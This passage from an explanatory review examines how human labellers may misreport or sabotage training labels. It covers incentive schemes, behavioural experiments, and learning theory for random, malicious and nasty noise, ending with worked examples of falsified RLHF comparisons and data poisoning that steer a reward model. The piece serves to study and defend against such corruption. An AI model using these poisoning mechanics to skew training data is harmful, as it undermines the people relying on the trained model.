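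But such checks become expensive when workers start from an AI's suggested labels and the AI is usually right. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) consider workers who can either accept each suggestion or verify it. Verifying improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong. Suppose full effort costs a worker $0.50 per label and catches every error, while half the effort costs a quarter as much and catches half the errors. To get half the effort from workers, the company has to pay $5 per correct label if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $50 if it is wrong 1% of the time and $500 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule that pays only for accuracy or agreement, the necessary payment grows without limit as the AI improves, which they call incentive collapse.

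They propose planting errors. The company shows a wrong suggestion in a small share of tasks for which it knows the correct label, and pays a bonus to workers who correct it. If one task in 20 contains a planted error and the bonus is $10, the worker again makes half the effort. The bonuses cost an average of $0.25 per task, however accurate the AI is. This works only if workers can't tell the planted errors from the AI's real ones.

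Planted errors do little to stop labellers who want to steer the result. The company can plant them only where it is sure of the correct label, and Mona has no reason to lie about those claims. She could collect every bonus and still mislabel the disputed claim about her supplement.

Deliberate false labels also do not always serve a labeller's view of how a model should behave. Another contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training, and sometimes chose at random. They doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

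## What people do when their answers shape the result: bargaining games and staff ratings

The theory shows when a false label would benefit the labeller, but people may not notice the opportunity or may choose not to take it. The cases of Zara's shop managers and the contractor who sometimes chose the worst chatbot answers are only weak evidence that people misreport strategically. Experiments and company records provide better evidence.

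### Turning down money to train an AI

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether people choose differently when they know an AI will learn from their choices. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people reject offers they consider unfair.

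Participants played 24 rounds as the second player, half with an AI and half with another person. Offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of a fixed $10, and Treiman and colleagues counted offers of $3 or less as unfair. In the first experiment, 110 people learned beforehand that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. A webcam icon reminded them of this in every round. The 103 people in the control group heard nothing about training.

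People training an AI rejected more unfair offers than those who were not. The reported test result implies a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the variation between individuals. The two groups responded similarly to offers of $4 or more.

The money at stake was tiny. Participants received a bonus of 5% of what they earned in one randomly drawn round. If all six amounts were equally common, someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up 5 cents on average. The bonus was due to rise to 15% in the later session. An AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 could then bring a participant 45 cents more, so rejecting unfair offers could have made financial sense.

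A second experiment tested this explanation by adding a group of 107 people who trained an AI that only other participants would face. This group rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by about 0.7 standard deviations. The 127 people who expected to face their AI again also rejected more than the control group, by about 0.6 standard deviations, and the two training groups did not differ significantly. Expected earnings therefore cannot explain the whole effect.

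*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments with the same pattern. Each had roughly 200–300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a press release from Washington University in St. Louis. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes similar results in a variant where nobody in the study would ever meet the AI. The researchers also removed the webcam icon in case people were acting fairly because they felt watched, but the effect remained.

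The change also outlasted the training. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that when participants came back two or three days later and were told they were no longer training an AI, they played the same way as they had during training.

### False answers or sincere ones?

These experiments show that people change their choices when an AI will learn from them. It is less clear that they misreport.

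Suppose a participant would normally accept $2 out of $10 but rejects it to train the AI. If the normal choice is their true label, the rejection is a misreport. But people can accept $2 because they want the money and still think the offer is unfair. If the question is how an AI should split the $10, rejecting the offer may be the more honest answer.

Whether the change harms the data therefore depends on what the AI is for. A company that wants an AI to make offers people consider fair might get better data from people who know they are training it, but a company that wants to predict what people will accept would get worse data. Treiman told a reporter that people who knew they were training a self-driving car might drive especially carefully. The car would not learn that drivers in St. Louis often run short yellow lights, which could make it more dangerous there.

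The motive is also uncertain, because the researchers did not ask participants for their reasons. Kool said in the press release that "they may not really be thinking about the future consequences". The experience might simply have strengthened their usual tendency to reject unfair offers.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tried to separate intuition from calculation. An AI learned from participants how to respond to offers, and some participants expected to make offers to it later. To earn as much as possible, these participants should have accepted every offer, which would have brought in money immediately and taught the AI to accept the low offers they could make later. Across three experiments, participants still rejected unfair offers.

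Treiman and colleagues conclude that people relied more on intuition than on deliberation. Their result is evidence against the idea that people were planning to maximise their earnings, but it doesn't rule out deliberation, because someone who had thought carefully and wanted AIs to refuse unfair deals would also have rejected the offers.

The persistence of this behaviour after training is harder to reconcile with deliberate misreporting, because a strategic labeller would have gone back to taking the money once their choices no longer had any influence. Treiman and colleagues attribute the persistence to habit, though some participants may have changed their minds about which offers are acceptable.

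The ultimatum game also lacks the conflict that gives Ana a reason to mislabel a song lyric. Participants did not know of anyone training the AI in the opposite direction, so they had nobody to outweigh. They also did not know how the AI would learn, so they could not work out the most effective answer. The experiments support the assumption that people care about what they teach a model even when they gain nothing from it, but they do not show how far people would exaggerate to counter opponents.

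Treiman's own use of social media is a clearer case of strategy. She told the reporter that she swipes past some videos quickly so that the algorithm will show her fewer like them. But this affects only her own recommendations, and nobody else has a reason to counteract it.

### Rating colleagues who compete for promotion

Staff ratings can involve a direct conflict of interest. *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* (Huang, Shum and colleagues, 2019) analysed five years of records from a Chinese professional service firm. Each year, employees in seven departments anonymously rated themselves and everyone else in their department from 0 to 10. The data cover 153 employees and 7,778 ratings.

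To qualify for promotion, employees had to meet objective requirements for attendance, academic qualifications, project experience and tenure, and rank in the top half of those at the same level in their department. Giving a low rating to a colleague at the same level could therefore improve an employee's own chances. Companies also use such ratings as data for machine-learning models that predict careers and resignations.

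Huang and colleagues first calculated where each employee would have ranked if only that person's own ratings had counted. On average, employees would have ranked 6.5 percentage points higher in their department than they did, which is less than one place in a department of 12 people. The median gain was 3.7 points, and at least a quarter of employees would not have gained.

The paper presents this as preliminary evidence of manipulation, but employees who sincerely overestimate themselves relative to their colleagues would also rate themselves too high.

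The main analysis avoids this problem by leaving out the self-ratings. It compares ratings from "peers", who have the same rank as the person they rate, with ratings from everyone else in the department. Peers compete for the same promotions, especially with colleagues who have already met the objective requirements. Huang and colleagues argue that if peers rated honestly, whether a colleague has met these requirements should affect their ratings in the same way as it affects everyone else's.

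The table shows the estimated differences, in points on the ten-point scale, from the rating a non-peer gives a colleague who has not yet met the requirements. The estimates adjust for differences between the people rated, ranks, departments and years.

| Rater | Colleague has not met the requirements | Colleague has met them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different rank | 0 | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| Same rank (peer) | +0.44 | +0.11 | −0.33 |

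When someone meets the requirements, ratings from non-peers rise slightly, but ratings from peers fall. Huang and colleagues call this "discriminatory generosity" and interpret it as strategic. They think peers mark down their strongest competitors and may overrate weaker ones to hide that they are doing so.

The pattern rules out ordinary self-flattery, but the evidence for strategy is weaker than the paper suggests. Peers rate qualified colleagues only 0.06 points lower than non-peers do. Most of the effect comes from peers' generous ratings of colleagues who have not yet qualified. Someone who wanted only to improve their own position would give those colleagues low ratings too, because they can also take a place in the top half of the ranking.

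Sincere judgments could produce a similar pattern. Tenure is one of the requirements, so colleagues who have not yet met the requirements are often newer. Peers might judge newcomers more kindly because they work closely with them, and expect more of those colleagues later. Peers could also resent a successful rival and honestly believe that the rival's work is poor. Huang and colleagues write that personal interest can distort ratings "either wittingly or unwittingly". The analysis also does not adjust for some raters being generally more lenient than others.

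Further evidence comes from the department heads, whom Huang and colleagues treat as having no strategic motive. The heads' ratings have a correlation of 0.83 with the average rating from non-peers, but only 0.52 with the average from peers. However, the peer average seems to combine fewer ratings, since the overall average is almost identical to the non-peer average. An average of fewer ratings contains more random variation, which would lower the correlation even if everyone were honest.

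Data on the raters' own situations would allow a stronger test. An employee who has qualified and ranks close to the middle has much more to gain from marking down a rival than one who cannot be promoted that year. If only the first kind of employee marked down rivals, a general bias among peers would be a less plausible explanation.

Whatever the motive, peers had limited influence at this firm because so many others also rated each employee. Huang and colleagues estimated how each person's chance of promotion would change without the peer ratings. For 47% of employees it would not change, and the standard deviation of the changes was about 7 percentage points. A false rating from one peer would usually have had a much smaller effect.

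### Workers who keep their knowledge to themselves

People may also want a model to learn less from them, regardless of what it learns. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) studies workers whose employers record how they do their jobs and can use the recordings to train an AI that does similar work. A better AI makes the employer less dependent on these workers, so sharing knowledge now may reduce their wages later.

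Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises an experiment from the March 2026 version of the paper. The 971 participants came from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take surveys. Half of them, chosen at random, watched a video explaining that records of workers' behaviour, including the participants' own survey answers, can train AI systems. The others watched an equivalent video that did not mention this use of their data.

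The researchers then offered participants a $10 bonus for sharing the data from their past survey. In the group that had learned about AI training, 41% refused, compared with 25% in the control group. The informed participants were also less willing to take future surveys at their existing wage. The refusals are stronger evidence than answers to a question about intentions, because refusing cost participants $10, far more than participants in the 2023 ultimatum games could lose.

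Refusing to share data differs from mislabelling it because an expert who withholds all their labels gives up their influence on the result. In the comment filter from the first section, if Ana refuses to label any comments, the best-fit rule uses only Ben's and Carla's labels and keeps the threshold at five swear words. If she instead mislabels the song lyric, the threshold drops to two.

Even if every label is true, withholding can still distort a model if the people who refuse have different views from those who agree. For example, a company that trained a chatbot only on data from willing workers might miss the opinions of those who distrust AI most.

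The theoretical model in the 2025 draft does not distinguish between the two. Each worker has a level of knowledge contribution, which they can lower in ways such as avoiding documentation or "contaminating data". The AI gets worse as contributions fall, but workers cannot steer it towards a particular behaviour. The model therefore fits a worker who fears being replaced, but not a labeller like Ana.

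The model does resemble strategic labelling in one way. It assumes that workers' contributions can substitute for each other, so a worker gains little by holding back if colleagues have already taught the AI most of what it needs. Similarly, a labeller gains little by misreporting if their label is unlikely to change the result.

In an experiment in the 2025 draft, Cullen and colleagues also asked 1,039 full-time workers how willing they would be to share knowledge in their main jobs. They combined answers about five ways of sharing, such as documenting work or giving a recorded demonstration. Unwillingness to share was 35% higher among workers who had learned about AI training than in the control group.

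Other questions were about whether monitored workers would change their pace, work quality or use of official systems. Deliberately poor work is the closest of these to a false label, because an AI might learn from it as an example of how to do the job. A combined measure of these changes was 19% higher in the informed group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The draft therefore gives better evidence that workers would withhold data than that they would corrupt it.

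In a much-quoted survey, 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*). Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, conducted the survey with the research firm Workplace Intelligence. The 29% does not show how many employees deliberately produced poor work to make AI look ineffective, because the survey also counted as sabotage refusing to use AI tools, using unapproved ones and entering company information into public ones. An employee who used an unapproved chatbot instead of the company's own would count as a saboteur without having affected any training data.

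### Comparing labels with and without influence

None of these studies observed paid annotators labelling data for a commercial model. A company could run such a test to find out whether its annotators misreport, because it controls which labels it uses for training.

The test would compare the same person's labels when they affect the result and when they don't. The company would randomly split the comments into two batches and tell annotators that it will train the filter on one and use the other only to study how people label. The table shows what would happen under each of the first section's four explanations for an odd label if Ana labelled many comments like the song lyric.

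| Explanation | Labels without influence | Labels with influence |
|---|---|---|
| Ana sincerely finds such comments abusive | hide | hide |
| Ana sometimes makes mistakes | mostly show | mostly show |
| Ana hides every comment with a swear word to save time | hide | hide |
| Ana misreports to get a stricter filter | show | hide |

Only misreporting should produce a consistent shift in the direction that Ana wants.

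The comparison has to keep everything else equal. Annotators may work less carefully if they think nothing depends on a batch, so both batches need the same pay and quality checks. The order of the batches also matters, because in the ultimatum game, people who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers after their influence had ended. A researcher who used the later session as a benchmark for their true preferences would have found almost no change, and might have concluded that training had no effect. Annotators should therefore start with the batch that has no influence, or the company should vary the order between annotators.

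Averages can also conceal strategic labelling. Suppose half the annotators want a stricter filter and the other half a more lenient one, and both groups falsify 10% of their labels in opposite directions. The overall share of "hide" labels may not change. The company would need to ask beforehand which kind of filter each annotator prefers, then analyse the two groups separately.

Even then, it could rarely identify an individual. Suppose Ana labels 30% of comments "hide" when she has no influence and 35% when she does. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 1,400 labels from her in each batch. A group of 100 annotators with similar aims could supply that many with only 14 labels each per batch. A skilled manipulator would be even harder to catch, because they would misreport only the few labels most likely to move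 the filter.

A shift would still not prove that people were reporting labels they did not believe. As in the ultimatum game, knowing that a label matters might lead someone to think harder about what is right. To separate the two explanations, the company could give annotators influence in both batches, but use the best-fit rule for one and a random dictator for the other. Annotators would have a reason to take both seriously, but only the best-fit rule could reward a false label. If their labels differed between the batches in the direction they wanted the filter to move, strategy would be a much better explanation than moral reflection. Annotators would need to understand both rules, though, and explaining the best-fit rule might teach some of them how to manipulate it.

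A company that cannot run an experiment can compare people who have a stake in the result with people who don't, as Huang and colleagues did with peers and non-peers. For the health claims, it could compare nutritionists who sell supplements with those who don't. But the sellers may sincerely believe in their products, so a difference between the two groups would not by itself show that the sellers are lying.

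The experiment also depends on annotators trusting the company. An annotator who suspects that the company will use the batch whose labels have no influence to catch liars has a reason to give the same false labels in both batches.

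## The same labels under random, strategic and adversarial error

A company that can't find out which annotators misreport could look for a learning rule that copes with false labels whatever their cause. Researchers have studied such rules since the 1980s, mostly in the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning model, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. The model assumes that one of the allowed classifiers is correct. The learner sees randomly drawn inputs with the labels this classifier gives them, and must find a classifier that very probably misclassifies at most a small share ε of future inputs.

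Researchers then add errors to the labels and ask how many a learner can tolerate. The answer depends heavily on how the errors arise.

### Random flips

In the mildest model, each label flips at random, independently and with the same probability η. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) illustrates this with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from luggage searches. Occasionally a search misses a smuggler's contraband, or finds contraband that someone else hid in an innocent traveller's bag.

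They prove that the best-fit rule still works if η is below 1/2 and there is enough data. Suppose a classifier is wrong about a share *d* of inputs. It contradicts a noisy label either when it is wrong and the label is intact, or when it is right and the label has flipped:

share of noisy labels contradicted = *d*(1 − η) + (1 − *d*)η = η + (1 − 2η)*d*

When η is 20%, the correct classifier contradicts 20% of the labels, and a classifier that is wrong on 10% of inputs contradicts 26%. The correct classifier therefore still fits best on average.

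The noise narrows the gap between these two classifiers from 10 percentage points to 6, a factor of 1 − 2η. Smaller gaps take more data to detect, so the data needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 2.8 for a flip rate η of 20%, 25 for 40% and 100 for 45%. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* proves that data growing at this rate is enough for the best-fit rule whenever the set of allowed classifiers is not too complex.

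The learner doesn't need to know η in advance, because it can estimate η well from the share of labels that the best-fitting classifier contradicts. But Angluin and Laird also show that finding this classifier can take an impractical amount of computing, even when the allowed classifiers are simple.

Real labellers make more mistakes on some inputs than on others. The bounded noise model, or Massart noise, lets each input have its own probability of a flipped label, up to a limit η below 1/2. According to *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025), this is equivalent to letting an adversary control a randomly drawn share η of the labels without seeing the data first.

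The limit has to hold for every input, not just on average. In an example from Angluin and Laird, 10% of inputs have a flip rate of 60% and the rest have a flip rate of 48%. The correct classifier contradicts 49.2% of the noisy labels, which is the average flip rate. A classifier that is wrong only about the first group contradicts 47.2%, so the best-fit rule would choose it instead.

*A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) notes that learning with bounded noise requires hardly more data than learning from clean labels if the maximum flip rate η stays well below 1/2. The difficulty is computational. If labels are flipped 20% of the time for half the inputs and never for the other half, the best classifier disagrees with 10% of all the observed labels, but research on fast algorithms has mostly aimed to guarantee an error rate close to 20%.

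### Errors that an adversary chooses

Valiant introduced a much harsher model, malicious noise, in 1985. Each example reaches the learner unchanged with probability 1 − η. Otherwise an adversary may replace both the input and the label with anything. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, prove that for almost any set of classifiers, no learner can guarantee an error below ε unless η is below ε/(1 + ε), however much data and computing power it has. A learner can therefore guarantee more than 90% accuracy only if the adversary controls less than about 9% of the examples.

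An example with a comment filter shows why. Suppose that 100 genuine comments include ten song lyrics, all correctly labelled "show", and that an adversary adds ten lyrics labelled "hide". The data would look the same if "hide" were correct and the adversary had added the ten lyrics labelled "show". The learner can only guess, and a wrong guess means an error on 10% of genuine comments. The adversary supplied 10 of the 110 examples, or 9.1%, which is ε/(1 + ε) for ε = 10%. More data would not help, because the two groups of lyrics would grow at the same rate.

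A classifier that tossed a coin for every lyric would be wrong about only 5% of genuine comments in either case. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) can therefore state a higher limit, 2ε/(1 + 2ε), for classifiers that can make random choices.

In the nasty noise model, the adversary sees all the examples before choosing which to corrupt. If 20 of 100 comments are lyrics labelled "show", changing ten of those labels to "hide" splits the lyrics evenly between the two labels, so corrupting 10% of the data can cause errors on 20% of comments. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for classifiers that make no random choices, the lowest error a learner can guarantee at noise rate η is η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise. *Robust Learning with Optimal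 Error* (2026) presents a learner that achieves about 1.5η under nasty noise, which is possible only with some randomness.

Blanc and colleagues also found that the adversary's freedom to pick examples makes learning little harder for fast algorithms that must work however often each kind of input occurs. Any set of classifiers that a fast algorithm can learn under malicious noise is also learnable by a fast algorithm under nasty noise at the same rate, although the error rises by roughly η. Unlike the malicious adversary, the nasty adversary can remove good examples, but this has the same effect as making some inputs rarer, which the algorithm must handle anyway.

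If the algorithm needs to work only for one known distribution of inputs, the difference between malicious and nasty adversaries can be arbitrarily large, under a standard assumption from cryptography. The proof uses classifiers whose labels encode a secret key. A malicious adversary can add an example that contradicts part of the key, but the learner can detect the contradiction and treat that part as unreliable. A nasty adversary can overwrite the original label, so the learner sees no contradiction.

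The difference between malicious and nasty noise is limited for algorithms whose result stays the same when an input is added twice, once with each label. The best-fit rule is one such algorithm, because the pair adds exactly one error to every classifier. Any such algorithm that withstands malicious noise at some rate can be turned into one that withstands nasty noise at just under half that rate.

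Like the nasty adversary, strategic labellers choose which labels to falsify. Ana, for example, changed the one label out of five that moved the comment filter towards her preference. A limit that assumes labels are wrong at random could therefore underestimate the effect of misreporting.

### One hundred labels

The three kinds of error can have very different effects on the same data. Suppose five labellers supply 20 labels each, and the best-fit rule must choose between "all positive" and "all negative". Three labellers each have 11 positive and 9 negative true labels, and the other two have only negative ones. The totals are 33 positive and 67 negative, so "all negative" wins by 34.

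| Error | Labels changed | Positive | Negative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33 | 67 | all negative |
| Random flips at a rate of 20% (average) | 20 | 39.8 | 60.2 | all negative |
| One labeller exaggerates | 9 | 42 | 58 | all negative |
| Three labellers exaggerate | 27 | 60 | 40 | all positive |
| An adversary picks the labels | 18 | 51 | 49 | all positive |

Random flips reduce the expected lead from 34 to 20.4, again by the factor 1 − 2η, and have a less than 1% chance of reversing the result. Some turn positive labels into negative ones, which partly offsets the flips from negative to positive. Even 27 random flips, as many as the three exaggerating labellers make, would produce only about 42 positive labels on average.

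The three labellers with mixed labels prefer "all positive", which contradicts 9 of each labeller's true labels instead of 11. If each of them reports 20 positives, the result is "all positive". Their error drops from 55% to 45%, the other two labellers' error rises from zero to 100%, and the total number of contradicted true labels rises from 33 to 67.

None of the three could have done this alone, though any two could. Once all three exaggerate, any one of them could go back to honest labels without changing the result. So whether the other two are both honest or both exaggerating, someone who knew exactly what they would report would have no reason to lie. But exaggerating has no downside here and might help, so all three may do it without agreeing on a plan.

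An adversary who wants "all positive" needs only 18 flips because it changes only negative labels. Random noise causes more flips than that on average. The adversary's success also depends on whether it can pick the examples. A malicious adversary with a noise rate of 20% controls about 20 randomly drawn labels, of which about 13 are negative. Turning those positive gives about 46 positives in total, which is usually not enough. A nasty adversary can choose which 20 labels to change, so it can reach 53 positives.

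In a very large dataset with the same proportions, nasty noise could reverse the result at any rate above 17%, and malicious noise could at any rate above about 25%. Random flips would have to reach 50% to do the same.

### What the cause of an error changes

| | Random | Strategic | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | slips | labellers want a result closer to their own true labels | someone wants a bad result |
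| If the designer changes the learning rule | the errors stay the same | the lies change, and may stop | the attack changes |
| Errors on different inputs | independent | connected by the labeller's aim | connected by the adversary's aim |
| More data | averages the errors out | no help if the same sorts of people supply it | no help if the corrupted share stays the same |
| Assumes a correct label | yes | no, only each labeller's true label | yes |

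With ten times as many labels in the same proportions, the chance that random flips at a rate of 20% reverse the result would fall below one in a trillion. But if the three labellers exaggerated, they would still win, by 600 to 400. A company that responds to poor results by collecting more labels from the same annotators is treating the errors as random, and may get more of the same false labels.

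The last row of the table matters because the guarantees for random and adversarial noise measure how close the learner comes to the correct classifier, and the example has no correct classifier. Agnostic learning, which Servedio also describes, doesn't assume there is one. The learner only has to do almost as well as the best allowed classifier. This suits labellers who disagree, but it counts errors against the labels the learner receives. After the three labellers exaggerate, "all positive" contradicts 40 of the 100 reported labels, the fewest of any allowed classifier. By the agnostic standard this is the best possible result, even though "all positive" contradicts 67 true labels.

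### Is strategic noise a middle case?

Chen and colleagues describe strategic noise as the "middle ground" between random and adversarial noise. They think it is often too pessimistic to assume deliberate sabotage, and note that this assumption mostly leads to negative results. A designer can get honest labels from strategic labellers by choosing a rule under which honesty serves their interests, but a saboteur has a reason to lie under any rule that would otherwise produce a good classifier.

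Strategic error falls between random and adversarial error in motive, but the damage it does doesn't necessarily fall between theirs. An adversary who can change the same labels as the strategic labellers can do at least as much harm, because it could always copy their lies. *Adversaries With Incentives* (2024) proves a similar ordering for people who alter the inputs to a classifier that has already been trained. A designer who prepares only for opponents with plausible aims can reach a lower worst-case loss than one who prepares for every possible opponent.

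The ordering no longer holds when the two groups differ in size. Limits for malicious and nasty noise are useful only if the corrupted share is small, but everyone who supplies labels may be strategic. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that methods built to withstand arbitrary behaviour usually assume that the vast majority of users are honest. In the example, people with a reason to lie hold 60 of the 100 labels and falsify 27. If the nasty noise rate η is 27%, the error limit of 2η is 54%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

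Robust methods that remove outliers, a common approach, could make things worse. After the exaggeration, three labellers report only positives and two report only negatives, so dropping the smaller group would remove the only people who told the truth. Farhadkhani and colleagues add that in a political controversy, removing outliers can amount to silencing a minority, which would be a problem even if everyone were honest.

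Strategic noise can do less damage than random noise. When all three representatives on the strike committee exaggerated, 60 of the 150 labels were false, yet the decision was the same as with honest reports. Random flips at the same 40% rate would have shrunk the lead from ten labels to two on average and reversed the decision about 40% of the time. Random flips weaken whichever side is ahead, but lies in opposite directions can cancel out. Hossain and Shah's worst cases for least squares were severe, but the average case in their experiments was less so.

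It seems better to treat strategic noise as a separate problem, because a rule that solves it can handle random and adversarial error poorly. Projected majority, which counts all of a labeller's labels as whichever kind that labeller gave most often, gives none of the five labellers a reason to lie. But it returns "all positive" by 60 to 40, the same decision that the exaggeration produced.

This decision is also fragile. An adversary could reverse it by changing two labels, which would turn one labeller's 11 positives and 9 negatives into 9 positives and 11 negatives. Under the best-fit rule, an adversary needed to change 18. Random flips at a rate of 20% would reverse the decision about 60% of the time. In this case the reversed decision contradicts fewer true labels, but a designer can't count on that.

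A designer who expects several kinds of error may therefore need protection against each. Farhadkhani and colleagues call strategyproofness and robustness to arbitrary behaviour complementary, and some rules offer a degree of both. For example, their system Licchavi limits how much influence any one user has on the shared model, whether that user is strategic or malicious.

### People who change their own data

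Strategic labelling differs from "strategic classification", in which people alter the information that describes them so that a classifier will treat them well. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, mention tax evaders who craft their returns to avoid an audit, home buyers who sign up for credit cards to improve their credit score, and spammers who rewrite emails to get past a filter. In strategic classification, the training labels, such as whether earlier borrowers repaid their loans, can all be true.

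A strategic labeller also acts before training, in order to influence the classifier, whereas in strategic classification the designer usually announces the classifier first. People then decide whether a better result is worth the effort or expense of changing their data.

A designer who knows how much effort manipulation takes can allow for it. Suppose a lender wants to accept applicants with a credit score of at least 600, and applicants can add up to 30 points before the effort outweighs the value of the loan. If the lender raises the threshold to 630, only applicants with a true score of at least 600 can reach it. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) uses a raised threshold of this kind.

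But with the higher threshold, deserving applicants must manipulate their scores too. An applicant with a score of 610 would be refused the loan unless they inflated it. Dong and colleagues raise this objection for spam filters, which should not require honest senders to disguise their emails. In their model only the spammers are strategic, and the designer learns from their behaviour without knowing how hard it is for them to alter their emails.

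Some people respond to a classifier by becoming better qualified. Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, give the example of a school that publishes the test score it requires for admission. Students just below that score may study harder, and the school would be glad to admit those who then reach it. A strict classifier works well here because qualified students it would reject may still be able to reach the required score. Sharma and Sun also allow for bounded noise in the training labels, since a weak student may get lucky if the test covers the few topics they studied.

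Methods for malicious noise rely on a large share of clean examples, but Balcan and Beyhaghi point out that every applicant may have altered their data, just as every labeller may have misreported. Their algorithm avoids the problem by asking for the true labels only of people it has rejected. In their model, people alter their data only if it gets them accepted, so the data of rejected applicants must be genuine. This method would not carry over to labelling, where giving a false label often takes no more effort than giving a true one. In the example with 100 labels, a labeller who exaggerated alone would not change the result, but the nine labels would still be false.

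### A fixed share of bad comparisons

Some research on training chatbots assumes that a fixed share of people's comparisons between answers is corrupt, regardless of who supplied them or why. This amounts to malicious or nasty noise in RLHF data. Blanc and colleagues note that these noise models are closely related to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful training examples. A company can use methods that assume a fixed corrupt share without knowing its annotators' motives, provided it has a reliable upper limit on that share.

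That limit is hard to set for strategic annotators, because the number of false labels depends on the learning rule and what the other annotators do. In the nuclear power example, Iris falsified 2 of the 18 comparisons, or 11%, by claiming to prefer two poor answers to A, so that B got the highest score. A method that tolerated 11% false labels might have stopped her.

Suppose Gita, who prefers A, uses the same trick against B. The share of false comparisons doubles to 22%. But B now wins only five comparisons and A still wins six, so the reward model gives A the highest score, as it would have if everyone had been honest.
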